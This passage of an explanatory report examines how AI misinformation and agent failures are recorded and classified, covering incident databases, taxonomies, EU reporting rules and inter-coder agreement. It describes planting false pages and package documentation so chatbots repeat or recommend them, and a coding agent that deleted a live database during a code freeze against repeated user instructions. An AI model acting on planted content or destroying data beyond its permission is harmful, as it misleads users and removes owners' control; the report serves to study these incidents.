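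The method works best in what Ferentinos and colleagues call a data void, a subject with very little information about it. A false claim about a famous company appears alongside thousands of accurate pages, but if the subject is an obscure product or a news story that broke an hour ago, a few professional-looking pages may be all the chatbot can find. Ferentinos and colleagues recommend looking for several authoritative sources and flagging subjects that only little-known sites discuss. This would also flag some accurate information, because little-known sites may be the first to report a real event.

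OECD's *AI Chatbots Manipulated to Spread Misinformation via Simple Online Tricks* reports that in February 2026 researchers showed they could get ChatGPT and Google's AI to repeat false content by publishing it online. The summary lists health and finance among the subjects at risk.

The OECD's monitor classes this as an incident on the grounds that the chatbots were already misleading users. But its entry, which an AI system wrote, doesn't identify anyone who believed a planted claim or lost anything as a result. Under the OECD's definitions, "hazard" seems to be the better label. The demonstration is good evidence that planting claims can work, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

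Attackers have tried something similar on software developers. 張 describes PromptMink, a campaign that researchers link to North Korea and date back to September 2025. The attackers published packages that worked as advertised, with persuasive documentation written so that language models would recommend them. Each package then brought in a second one containing malware. Early versions targeted developers working with the cryptocurrency platform Solana. Researchers also found Reddit posts, apparently from AI bots, praising the packages.

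Unlike slopsquatting, this attack does not require the model to make anything up. The package exists and does what its documentation promises, so checking that the name is real would not help. The recommendation is misleading because it does not mention the malware. PromptMink was aimed at real targets, but 張 does not say how many developers installed a package because a model recommended it.

### Agents that act on false beliefs

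An agent with access to a company's computers can act on false information about them, like the customer-service agent that refunds a delivered parcel. It might record a failed backup as finished and then delete the original files, or treat a live database as a test copy.

A frequently cited loss of this general kind occurred in July 2025 on Replit, a platform for building software with AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records that a coding agent reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The agent had been given a task and could issue commands without approval for each one.

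The available records document the loss but don't establish that a false belief caused it. The agent may have misjudged the state of the database, or it may have had the facts right and disregarded the instructions. Only the first would be misinformation. A log of what the agent read and wrote before the deletion could help distinguish the two, although a model's own explanation afterwards might also be false.

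In the react-codeshift case, by contrast, the false statement is on record, in instruction files that referred to a nonexistent package as if it were real, but nothing was lost. A case with proof of both the false statement and the resulting damage would be stronger evidence than either of these.

Uncertainty about the cause matters less for prevention, because the database would probably have survived if the agent had been unable to delete live data without a person's approval.

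### What the Agent Incident Registry can show

Kumar and colleagues gathered 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and press reports, and merged duplicates. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a supporting quotation.

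The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. In 81 of these (24%), the harm was realised, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. This is distinct from a demonstration that harm was possible.

It would be easy to read this as a 24% chance that an agent failure causes harm, or even that an agent does. Kumar and colleagues reject such readings, and their own breakdown makes the reason clear:

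| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the real world | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw that researchers disclosed responsibly | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |
| All | 336 | 81 |

Attacks and accidents mostly come to light because they have hurt somebody, while researchers try to find flaws before anyone gets hurt. The 24% therefore depends largely on how many records of each kind the collection contains. If researchers disclosed another 164 flaws and two had caused harm, the share would fall to 17% even if no agent had become safer.

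Embrace The Red, a security research site, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Estimating risk would also require a figure for total use, which the registry does not have. Companies seldom announce that a safeguard worked, and some harmful events never become public. Kumar and colleagues therefore do not offer 40% or any other figure as a corrected estimate.

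A single record can also cover anything from one deleted database to a campaign involving hundreds of malicious packages. "Realised harm" is a similarly broad category. In the full collection, it includes a 2024 research demonstration in which people downloaded a package more than 30,000 times and companies used it in their code. That affected real people, but it is hardly comparable to losing a production database.

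The registry's published totals do not show how many of the 81 harmful events began with a false statement, because the registry has no category for false output. It sorts causes into categories such as malicious instructions, malicious components and autonomous action without an attacker. The closest group, which is outside the main analysis, consists of 36 of the 487 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output. Of these, 31 involved realised harm, but the output was not necessarily false.

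The registry is more useful for finding what security tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The full registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database by accident. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate, but anyone can check this gap by reading the test cases.

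### Does security require an attacker?

Those 92 failures raise the question of whether a harmful mistake is a security matter if nobody intended it, and OWASP's 2025 entry on misinformation says it is. In one scenario, a company offers a medical chatbot without making sure that it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP calls this a breakdown of safety and security and states that it needs no malicious attacker.

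One argument for this view is that an attack and an accident can cause the same loss. A company whose customer database has disappeared needs its backups whether an intruder deleted it or an agent deleted it by mistake. Many of the safeguards are also the same, such as limiting what an agent may do and requiring approval for drastic steps. A security team that considers only attacks may give an agent far more power than it needs because nobody outside the company can reach the agent.

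Accidental errors can also give attackers an opening. For about three months, the name react-codeshift was only a mistake in some instruction files. Anyone could have turned it into an attack by registering the name, and the files people had copied would have looked the same. A team that waited for an attacker before treating the error as a security problem would have acted too late.

The case for a narrower definition starts from the fact that attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to defences. Checking that a package exists is a good defence against a model's accidental errors, but it fails once an attacker has registered the name, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. Similarly, average error rates are informative about accidents but can mislead about attacks, since an attacker will look for the one question that reliably produces a useful mistake. Security specialists are trained to think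 about such opponents, but they have no special ability to judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound, which is a job for doctors and the people who test the product.

The broad definition also has no obvious limit. If every costly false statement counts as a security failure, so does a misprinted price list. A ranked list of security risks should help a team decide what to do first, and it becomes less useful as it includes more problems that other departments are better placed to solve.

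The narrower view is more convincing for the medical chatbot and Air Canada's refund policy, because both companies needed accurate answers and tighter access controls would not have provided them. It is less convincing for an agent that can delete data or send payments, because deciding what a program is allowed to do has always been security work, whatever prompts the program to act. The false reports to curl fall between these cases, since many of the people who send them may be sincere, but the reports take up a security team's time.

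OWASP's definition of misinformation covers all these cases, so a practitioner who takes the narrower view could vote it low on a list of security risks and still consider it a serious problem.

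## How a harmful event enters an incident database

A harmful event enters an incident database only after somebody has noticed it, linked it to an AI system and made it public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this route as a funnel in which events drop out at each of six steps. Incident records therefore have a narrower basis than a vote on security risks, which can draw on anything the voters have seen or heard at work.

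### From false answer to published report

The first step in recording a harmful event is detecting it. Misinformation is harder to detect than a car crash because it is credible by definition, which is also what makes it harmful. Suppose a housing charity's chatbot tells tenants that they have 28 days to appeal against an eviction notice, when the limit is 14. Tenants who appeal within two weeks never learn that the answer was wrong, and some who appeal too late assume they misread it. Unless someone compares the answer with the actual rule, nobody can report the error.

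A tenant who discovers the error must then trace it to the chatbot. If a caseworker copied the answer into an email, the tenant will probably blame the caseworker. Even in published cases, the AI's developer is often unknown. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that this is true of more than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023. Daniel Atherton, an editor at AIID, told Booth that news reports about scams on Facebook name its owner, Meta, but not the tool the scammers used.

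The tenant also needs evidence. Moffatt kept a screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot, but many people close the chat without saving it. Someone then has to make the event public. The charity may prefer to correct its chatbot quietly, and a tenant facing eviction has more urgent things to do than contact a newspaper. If a story appears, a database's editors or software still have to find it and decide that the event falls within the database's rules.

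If half of the remaining events were lost at each of the six steps, fewer than 2 in 100 would reach a database. Nobody knows the true fractions, and they probably vary widely by type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect the best coverage for sudden, shocking events with vocal, English-speaking victims, such as a viral chatbot answer that leads an American company to issue a statement. They expect the worst coverage for slow harm spread across people with few resources. The eviction error could easily do more damage than the viral answer and still go unrecorded.

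### What each collection accepts

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. The main incident collections differ in what they accept and in who or what decides.

AIID relies on people to send in sources, mostly news articles. By the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to have read, so the reading habits of a fairly small group affect what the database contains.

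Editors then check for five things, all required by the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026): a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the system and the event, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal link, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

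Near harm means something outside the system prevented the damage. When a pharmacist catches a chatbot's dosing error in time, AIID can record the error as an incident, but the OECD would call it a hazard. If the chatbot's own safety filter had blocked the answer, AIID would usually leave the event out.

AIID also normally excludes wrong answers that nobody relied on and invented citations that a lawyer removes from a private draft. This is sensible for a collection of harms, but it means the number of records depends both on how often models make errors and on how often people catch them before they cause harm.

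At first, AIID's editors had no category for sources that described a risk without an event. A backlog of these submissions built up within two years of the database's launch, and AIID added a separate category for them, called "issues" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*).

AIAAIC accepts controversies as well as incidents, and a controversy can qualify even if no one has been harmed. For example, public anger at a company's plan to replace its helpline with a chatbot could qualify before the chatbot is in use.

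AIM uses software to do the work that editors do at AIID. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models read a summary of each event that involves AI and label the event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. They then label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. If one article describes a victim and two others discuss what might happen next, the event can be labeled a hazard.

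AIM adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. AIM compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and can merge them, but some duplicates remain. Lawsuits seem especially prone to duplication because they make news when someone files, when a judge rules and when the losing side appeals. AIID's editors attach later reports to the original incident. In March 2026, AIID had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident, according to figures in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

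Security teams also use databases of software flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each flaw a standard identifier. GHSA contains security advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub, and OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) collects advisories about open-source packages. Krawczyk and colleagues explain that vulnerability databases list weaknesses that attackers can exploit, while incident databases record events that have happened.

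A chatbot's false answer about refunds rarely counts as a vulnerability, because there is usually no faulty version to replace and the chatbot may be working as its developers intended. GHSA and OSV do list malicious packages, but an entry for a package that exploits a name invented by a language model would normally describe the malware without mentioning the model.

Applied to events that have become public, these rules give quite different results:

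| Event | AIID | AIM | CVE, GHSA and OSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer loses money because a chatbot misstated the refund rules | Incident | Incident, if "harm to property" includes such losses | No entry |
| A pharmacist stops an overdose that a chatbot recommended | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | No entry |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody uses | Normally excluded | Hazard at most | No entry |
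| A researcher finds a security flaw in chatbot software before any attacker does | Issue | Hazard | Vulnerability |

### Deciding on the event, the date and the cause

Editors have to make difficult choices even when the rules are clear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 AIID incidents to identify the most common problems.

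One difficulty is deciding where an incident begins and ends. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has separate entries for several failures of Tesla's driver-assistance software, including a sudden stop that allegedly caused a pile-up in a tunnel. But it has a single entry for an investigation that American regulators opened after more than a dozen fatal accidents, because the reports did not describe each accident well enough to tell them apart.

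Chatbots make this harder because one with millions of users can give thousands of them similar false answers. AIID lets editors record a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if the system, the cause and the harm are similar. Its current rules also allow one entry for a whole campaign and another for a notable event within it. The separate entry helps people find the event, but anyone adding up the entries will count it twice.

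Incidents are hard to date when the harm develops slowly. Dutch authorities, for example, wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because the authorities took many of the children into foster care.

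AIID's editors now use the date of the harmful event if they can establish it, otherwise the date when harm first occurred, and publication dates only as a last resort. Other collections have recorded less detail. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, found that AIID had fields for a start date and an end date, while AIAAIC had only a year. The choice of date can change a trend. Under AIID's rule, Moffatt's case dates from November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, but a chart that used the date of the tribunal's decision would put it in 2024, during the chatbot boom.

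Causation is the most difficult problem because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. One AIID entry concerns YouTube, whose recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's legitimacy. Paeth and colleagues use the entry to illustrate harm to society as a whole, but the effect of the recommendations is hard to establish. Some of those viewers would have looked for the videos anyway, and nobody can observe the same election without the recommendations. Paeth and colleagues accept that such questions may be unanswerable, and argue that databases should record the uncertainty instead of waiting for proof.

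### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Epidemiologists have long worked with incomplete reports from populations of unknown size. They start from a standard definition of a case and count cases separately from people exposed. Mengesha and colleagues' framework applies both ideas to AI.

An analyst begins with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count and over what period. For example, among customers who ask an airline's chatbot about refunds, how many receive a false answer each year? The analyst then estimates how exposure and harm changed between two periods. The combination determines the class:

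| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the question remains unclassifiable.

Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful responses therefore rose by two thirds, but their share of the conversations fell from 60% to about 33%. The framework classes this change as mitigating, with a probability of 59% after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

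Mengesha and colleagues based both estimates on OpenAI data, not on an incident database. For exposure, they took an October 2025 figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning, and applied it to other companies' chatbots and to both years. For harm, they used OpenAI's results for its own models on difficult conversations. The apparent improvement therefore depends almost entirely on one company's tests of its own products. Their method is still better than comparing raw counts, because readers can change any assumption they doubt and recalculate. A similar estimate for false refund answers would require figures that airlines seldom publish.

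### Do the records give a lower bound?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the true amount of harm cannot be lower than the amount recorded in incident databases. They concede that databases count some incidents more than once, but consider under-reporting so severe that the totals are probably still a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm.

Whether that is right depends on which errors are larger. Suppose that T harmful events really occurred and the database missed M of them. Suppose also that it contains D duplicates and F false entries, which wrongly blame AI or describe no actual harm. The database then shows

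T − M + D + F

This is a lower bound for T only if D + F is no greater than M.

Mengesha and colleagues' own searches show that D and F can be large. In AIM, they found 77 entries from 2025 that matched their question about self-harm, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The same filtering reduced the eight entries from 2024 to one case. Harm appears to have grown almost tenfold in a year if raw entries are counted, but a change from one case to three is too small to establish a trend.

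In AIID, a language model found 12 matching entries for 2025 and put the total harm at between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that total came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. But OpenAI's figure includes anyone who may have needed help, whether or not ChatGPT failed them. Three more of the 12 entries were safety tests, and only six described harm to individuals.

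Wrong attribution is harder to correct than duplication because an entry that wrongly blames AI looks like any other, whereas two entries about the same lawsuit resemble each other. AIID records allegations without determining whether they are true. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise or remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, but this works only if someone publishes a correction and an editor sees it.

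The lower bound almost certainly holds for false answers as a whole, because M includes all the errors that nobody detected. It is less certain for rare and dramatic harms such as deaths, because the press misses fewer of them and writes many articles about each.

Even a sound lower bound on the number of incidents is weak evidence about trends, because the recorded number can rise while the true number falls if journalists pay more attention. Atherton told Booth that increased media scrutiny is part of the reason for the recent growth in AIID's totals.

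### Reporting duties under the EU AI Act

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on journalists, because a company would have to report an incident whether or not it was newsworthy. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025).

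When the European Commission published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025, it expected the rules to apply from August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU passed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act to delay its rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Most of the Act's other provisions took effect in August 2026, but Article 73 has little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

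Companies such as OpenAI already have a separate reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

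A false answer does not trigger either duty by itself. Under the Act, a serious incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If Moffatt's case had happened in Europe, his loss of a few hundred dollars would not have been serious enough to qualify, and an airline's customer-service chatbot would not normally count as high-risk. The case of the man who ate sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT is more likely to qualify, because he spent three weeks in hospital and an indirect link between the chatbot and the harm is enough. But OpenAI would first have had to learn of the case and connect it to a conversation that his doctors never saw. Holmen's case could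 qualify without physical injury if regulators find that ChatGPT's story about him broke data protection law, though they have not yet decided.

Even when a company reports an incident, the public may never hear of it. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's authorities have no mandate to combine the reports or share them publicly. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a few frontier developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so they leave out almost all false answers.

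## How recorded incidents are sorted into categories

When a lawyer cites a court case that ChatGPT invented, an incident database could accurately file the event under false information, too much trust in software, or unreliable products. If the coder (the person or program that sorts the records) has to choose one label, that choice affects the total for misinformation.

### What each scheme is for

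The AI Incident Database (AIID) displays labels from three schemes. According to its *List of taxonomies*, the organisations that contributed the schemes are responsible for them.

The scheme with the widest coverage comes from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Lambros and Wilson describe as a collection of 777 risks from 43 published taxonomies. It has two parts. The causal taxonomy, as the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page sets it out, has three fields:

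- entity: whether an AI, a human or something else was the main cause
- intent: whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal
- timing: whether the risk arose before or after the system went into use

The domain taxonomy sorts by kind of risk. It has seven domains, including one for misinformation, divided into 23 subdomains (24 in MIT's more recent work). MIT built both parts to organise risks described in writing, so some labels suit a general concern better than a specific incident.

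The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a definition of harm with four elements: an entity that experienced harm, a harm event or issue, a direct link to the behaviour of a system, and a system that counts as AI. The definition appears in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. CSET distinguishes tangible harm, which is observable and verifiable, from intangible harm, which has no material effect or cannot be observed directly. The charts cover matters such as the sector and the degree of human oversight, but none has a category for misinformation, so a CSET coder can record that someone lost money because of a chatbot without recording that the chatbot's answer was false.

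The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. News reports seldom explain the last two, so coders mark a label as "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does, and attach the passage that supports it. "Misinformation Generation Hazard" is one of the most common known failures on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, with 36 incidents. Unlike "Limited Dataset", this label describes a bad output more than its technical cause.

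Krawczyk and colleagues found that coders have filled in the optional CSET and GMF fields inconsistently, so neither set of fields gives a total for the whole of AIID.

OWASP's list sorts weaknesses in software built on language models. People who catalogue such weaknesses disagree about whether misinformation is a security problem. The AI Vulnerability Database, one of the sources that Krawczyk and colleagues review, puts it under ethics.

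### The MIT labels that compete for false output

Five MIT subdomains could plausibly apply to an event in which AI output misled someone:

| Subdomain | Definition |
|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI systems "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information", which can give users false beliefs and undermine their autonomy. People who act on those beliefs can suffer physical, emotional or material harm. |
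| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | False content that AI tailors to each person creates filter bubbles, in which people see only what fits their existing beliefs. This weakens shared reality, social cohesion and politics. |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | People use AI for large disinformation campaigns, malicious surveillance, or sophisticated censorship and propaganda, "with the aim of manipulating political processes, public opinion, and behavior". |
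| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust AI systems, rely on them or treat them as human, and become dependent or form inappropriate expectations. This includes harm from "inappropriate use of AI in critical situations", such as a medical emergency. |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | AI systems "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", which leads to errors that can have significant consequences. |

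These labels overlap because they describe different parts of an event. Subdomain 3.1 is about the output, 4.1 is about the purpose of the people using the AI, 5.1 is about how users behave, and 7.3 is about the quality of the system. For example, if a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it in a filing, the output is false (3.1), the lawyer trusted the chatbot too much (5.1), and the system is unreliable (7.3).

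The word "inadvertently" in 3.1 greatly lowers the total because it excludes any false story that somebody deliberately used a model to write, even if the story deceives thousands of people. In this respect MIT's category is narrower than OWASP's, which doesn't depend on intent.

Coders rarely assign incidents to 3.2. AIID's page shows 109 incidents in the misinformation domain, 105 of them in 3.1, so at most four can be in 3.2. Filter bubbles, which fall under 3.2, develop slowly across a whole society, while incident databases are designed to record specific events.

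Two other subdomains also include some false output. Subdomain 4.3 covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, including impersonating a trusted person for money. Subdomain 2.2 covers security vulnerabilities and attacks, and its definition specifically includes the tools programmers use to build software.

### Four events under each scheme

The table below applies the published definitions to four kinds of event. Other defensible labels are in brackets. The labels are interpretations, and AIID's coders may have classified real cases differently.

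| Event | MIT causal taxonomy | MIT domain taxonomy | CSET | GMF | OWASP list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airline's chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund rule | AI, unintentional, after deployment | 3.1 (7.3) | Tangible harm: the customer lost money | Goal: chatbot. Failure: Misinformation Generation Hazard | Misinformation |
| A lawyer files a citation that a chatbot invented | AI (human), unintentional, after deployment | 3.1 (5.1, 7.3) | Tangible harm if the court fines the lawyer | Goal: chatbot. Failure: Misinformation Generation Hazard | Misinformation |
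| A programmer installs malware that an attacker published under a package name invented by a coding assistant | Human (AI), intentional, after deployment | 2.2 (3.1, 7.3) | Harm if the attacker steals money or data | Goal: code generation. Failure: Misinformation Generation Hazard (Unsafe Exposure or Access) | Misinformation (Supply Chain) |
| A political campaign publishes a fake video of a rival | Human (AI), intentional, after deployment | 4.1 (4.3) | Intangible harm to the rival | Goal: video generation. Failure: none obvious | Misinformation (other candidate risks) |

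Misinformation is a reasonable label for all four events under OWASP's list, but it is the best MIT domain label for only two of them. OWASP used the airline chatbot, invented court cases and invented packages as examples in its 2025 entry on misinformation. The label is less certain for the deepfake, partly because software that generates video need not be a language model. Lambros and Wilson also point out that such a video fits three of their 20 candidate risks at once.

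GMF's misinformation label fits three of the four events. It doesn't fit the deepfake well, because the software did what its user wanted and there may have been no technical failure. CSET has no misinformation label, though its coders could record harm in all four cases. For Air Canada, they would first have to decide whether the airline's chatbot was an AI system, which the evidence in the case does not settle.

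The package is especially hard to classify because it involves an accident followed by an attack. A coder who focuses on the recommendation would choose "AI" and "unintentional", while one who focuses on the malware would choose "human" and "intentional".

The entity field is also a poor way to separate mistakes from deliberate deception. Its definition of "AI" includes cases where the system itself generated harmful content, which could describe a deepfake. Of the 988 incidents on AIID's page, 416 are labelled intentional, but only 281 have a human as the main cause and 8 have "other". At least 127 must therefore be labelled both "AI" and "intentional", and anyone who assumed that all incidents caused by AI were accidents would misclassify them.

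### What happens when each incident gets one label

MIT's coders, human or machine, must choose one domain and one subdomain for each incident. This prevents double counting and makes the shares add up to 100%, but it leaves out any other categories that the incident also fit.

Under this rule, coders label two of the four events in the table as misinformation. If they could choose every label that fits, they would also give that label to the invented package, and the count for the same four events would rise to three.

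Allowing a second label could considerably increase the number of AIID incidents in subdomain 3.1. That subdomain contains 105 incidents, while 7.3 contains 253. Subdomain 7.3 covers chatbots as well as systems that do not produce statements for users, such as self-driving cars. If one in five of its incidents also involved a false or misleading statement, a second label would add about 51 incidents to 3.1, an increase of nearly half. The real fraction is unknown because each incident has only one label.

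As a possible remedy, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests that future work could score how relevant each of the seven domains is to an incident. A false medical answer could then score highly for both misinformation and system failure. Analysts would still have to decide what score an incident needs to count toward a domain.

### How language models sort the records

CSET had two human annotators classify each incident independently. Colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection again before publication. CSET developed and applied the scheme between June 2022 and June 2024. This process takes a lot of work when a database keeps growing, and switching to a new scheme means starting over.

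Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described a tool that uses a language model, originally a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to classify incidents. The tool calls the model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model reads the reports, summarises the incident, identifies the harms, and chooses the MIT domain, subdomain and causal labels. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm from structured information alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors.

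The severity ratings cover ten types of harm adapted from CSET's scheme, including physical harm, financial loss and harm to democratic norms. They help show how serious the harm from an incident was. The MIT domains describe risks, so they do not distinguish a false answer that led to a C$600 loss from one that led to a death.

The model also writes a short justification for each decision. Anyone who doubts a label can read the justification to look for the mistake, although it may also be wrong. Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and a few differed by much more. He advised readers to treat trends in the results as illustrative.

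MIT publishes the results as the AI Incident Tracker. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, Arcola AI now runs the sorting software, which has classified 1,600 incidents.

Automation makes it easy to re-sort the whole database with a better model, but doing so can change past totals. What appears to be an earlier, Spanish-language copy of the AI Incident Database's page lists 270 incidents under system safety and failures. The later page lists 261, although the totals for the four other domains shown on both pages grew. Some older incidents have probably moved to a different domain.

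Lambros and Wilson also used language models to sort the records in their OWASP study. Three models read each record separately, and each assigned it one of the 20 candidate risks or "out of scope". Lambros and Wilson treated unanimous votes as a sign of confidence and three different votes as a sign of ambiguity.

Several models can agree on the wrong label, however, particularly if they misread an unclear category in the same way. A human reviewer checked 1,200 of the records and overrode the models' consensus on 553. Because there was only one reviewer, it is unknown how often a second person would have made the same corrections.

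### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To find out whether a scheme gives consistent results, researchers have two coders apply it separately and compare their labels. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because coders sometimes agree by chance, especially if one label is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the fraction of incidents on which the coders agree, and p_e is the expected fraction if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

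Suppose that Ana and Ben sort 100 incidents into misinformation and everything else:

| | Ben: misinformation | Ben: something else |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: misinformation | 12 | 8 |
| Ana: something else | 8 | 72 |

Two labelers agree on 84 of 100 incidents, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.84. Each uses the misinformation label for 20% of incidents. By chance, both would choose it for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of incidents and both would reject it for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so their expected agreement, p_e, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement.

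Suppose Ben labels every incident "something else". He still agrees with Ana on 80 incidents, only four fewer than before. But the expected agreement is also 80%, so kappa falls to 0.

In the original example, Ana and Ben both report 20 cases of misinformation, but only 12 of them are the same. If Ana is right, Ben's precision and recall are both 60%, and his total is correct only because he missed 8 cases and wrongly included 8 others. Conversely, a program might agree with human coders on nearly every incident and still undercount misinformation, if most of its few errors are invented citations filed under overreliance. A good kappa therefore doesn't guarantee that a total is right.

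For labels with a natural order, such as severity ratings, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2.

### How well the AIID pipeline matches human coders

MIT's June 2026 update reports a small test of the software that sorts AIID incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and classified them separately, using the same instructions as the software. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each incident. MIT compared these labels with those from eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

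The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm, which counts as only fair agreement, and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. The domain, subdomain and causal labels have no natural order, so MIT measured agreement on them as the percentage of labels that matched. Coders are less likely to match by chance on these because they have more labels to choose from. Two coders who assigned the seven domains at random, in the same proportions as the sample, would agree about 16% of the time.

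With the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, domain and cause. The strongest models were slightly below the human level on subdomains, where the same incident might fit 3.1, 5.1 or 7.3, but MIT considers the gap too small to be meaningful. The models did worst on the EU AI Act, where four of the eight had a negative kappa.

MIT then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the reasoning behind the EU AI Act ratings and propose clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five sets of labels. It was also the most consistent model. On average, it gave the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

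These results are encouraging for the method, but they provide very little evidence about how it handles misinformation. The 10 incidents in the sample included one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Misinformation is not one of those three, so it had only one incident. A test this small cannot show how many misinformation incidents the software misses or how many other incidents it wrongly counts as misinformation.

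Ten incidents are also too few for a precise estimate of overall accuracy. If a model matched the consensus on eight of them, its true rate of agreement could be from about 44% to 97%. MIT tested the revised instructions on the same incidents that prompted the revisions, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. MIT plans a larger study, in which it would set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check later versions.

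The comparison with humans also slightly favours the models. MIT measured the reviewers' agreement with each other before they discussed their answers, but compared the models with the labels the reviewers settled on afterwards. Discussion probably removed some careless errors, making those labels easier to match.

### Intent and medium

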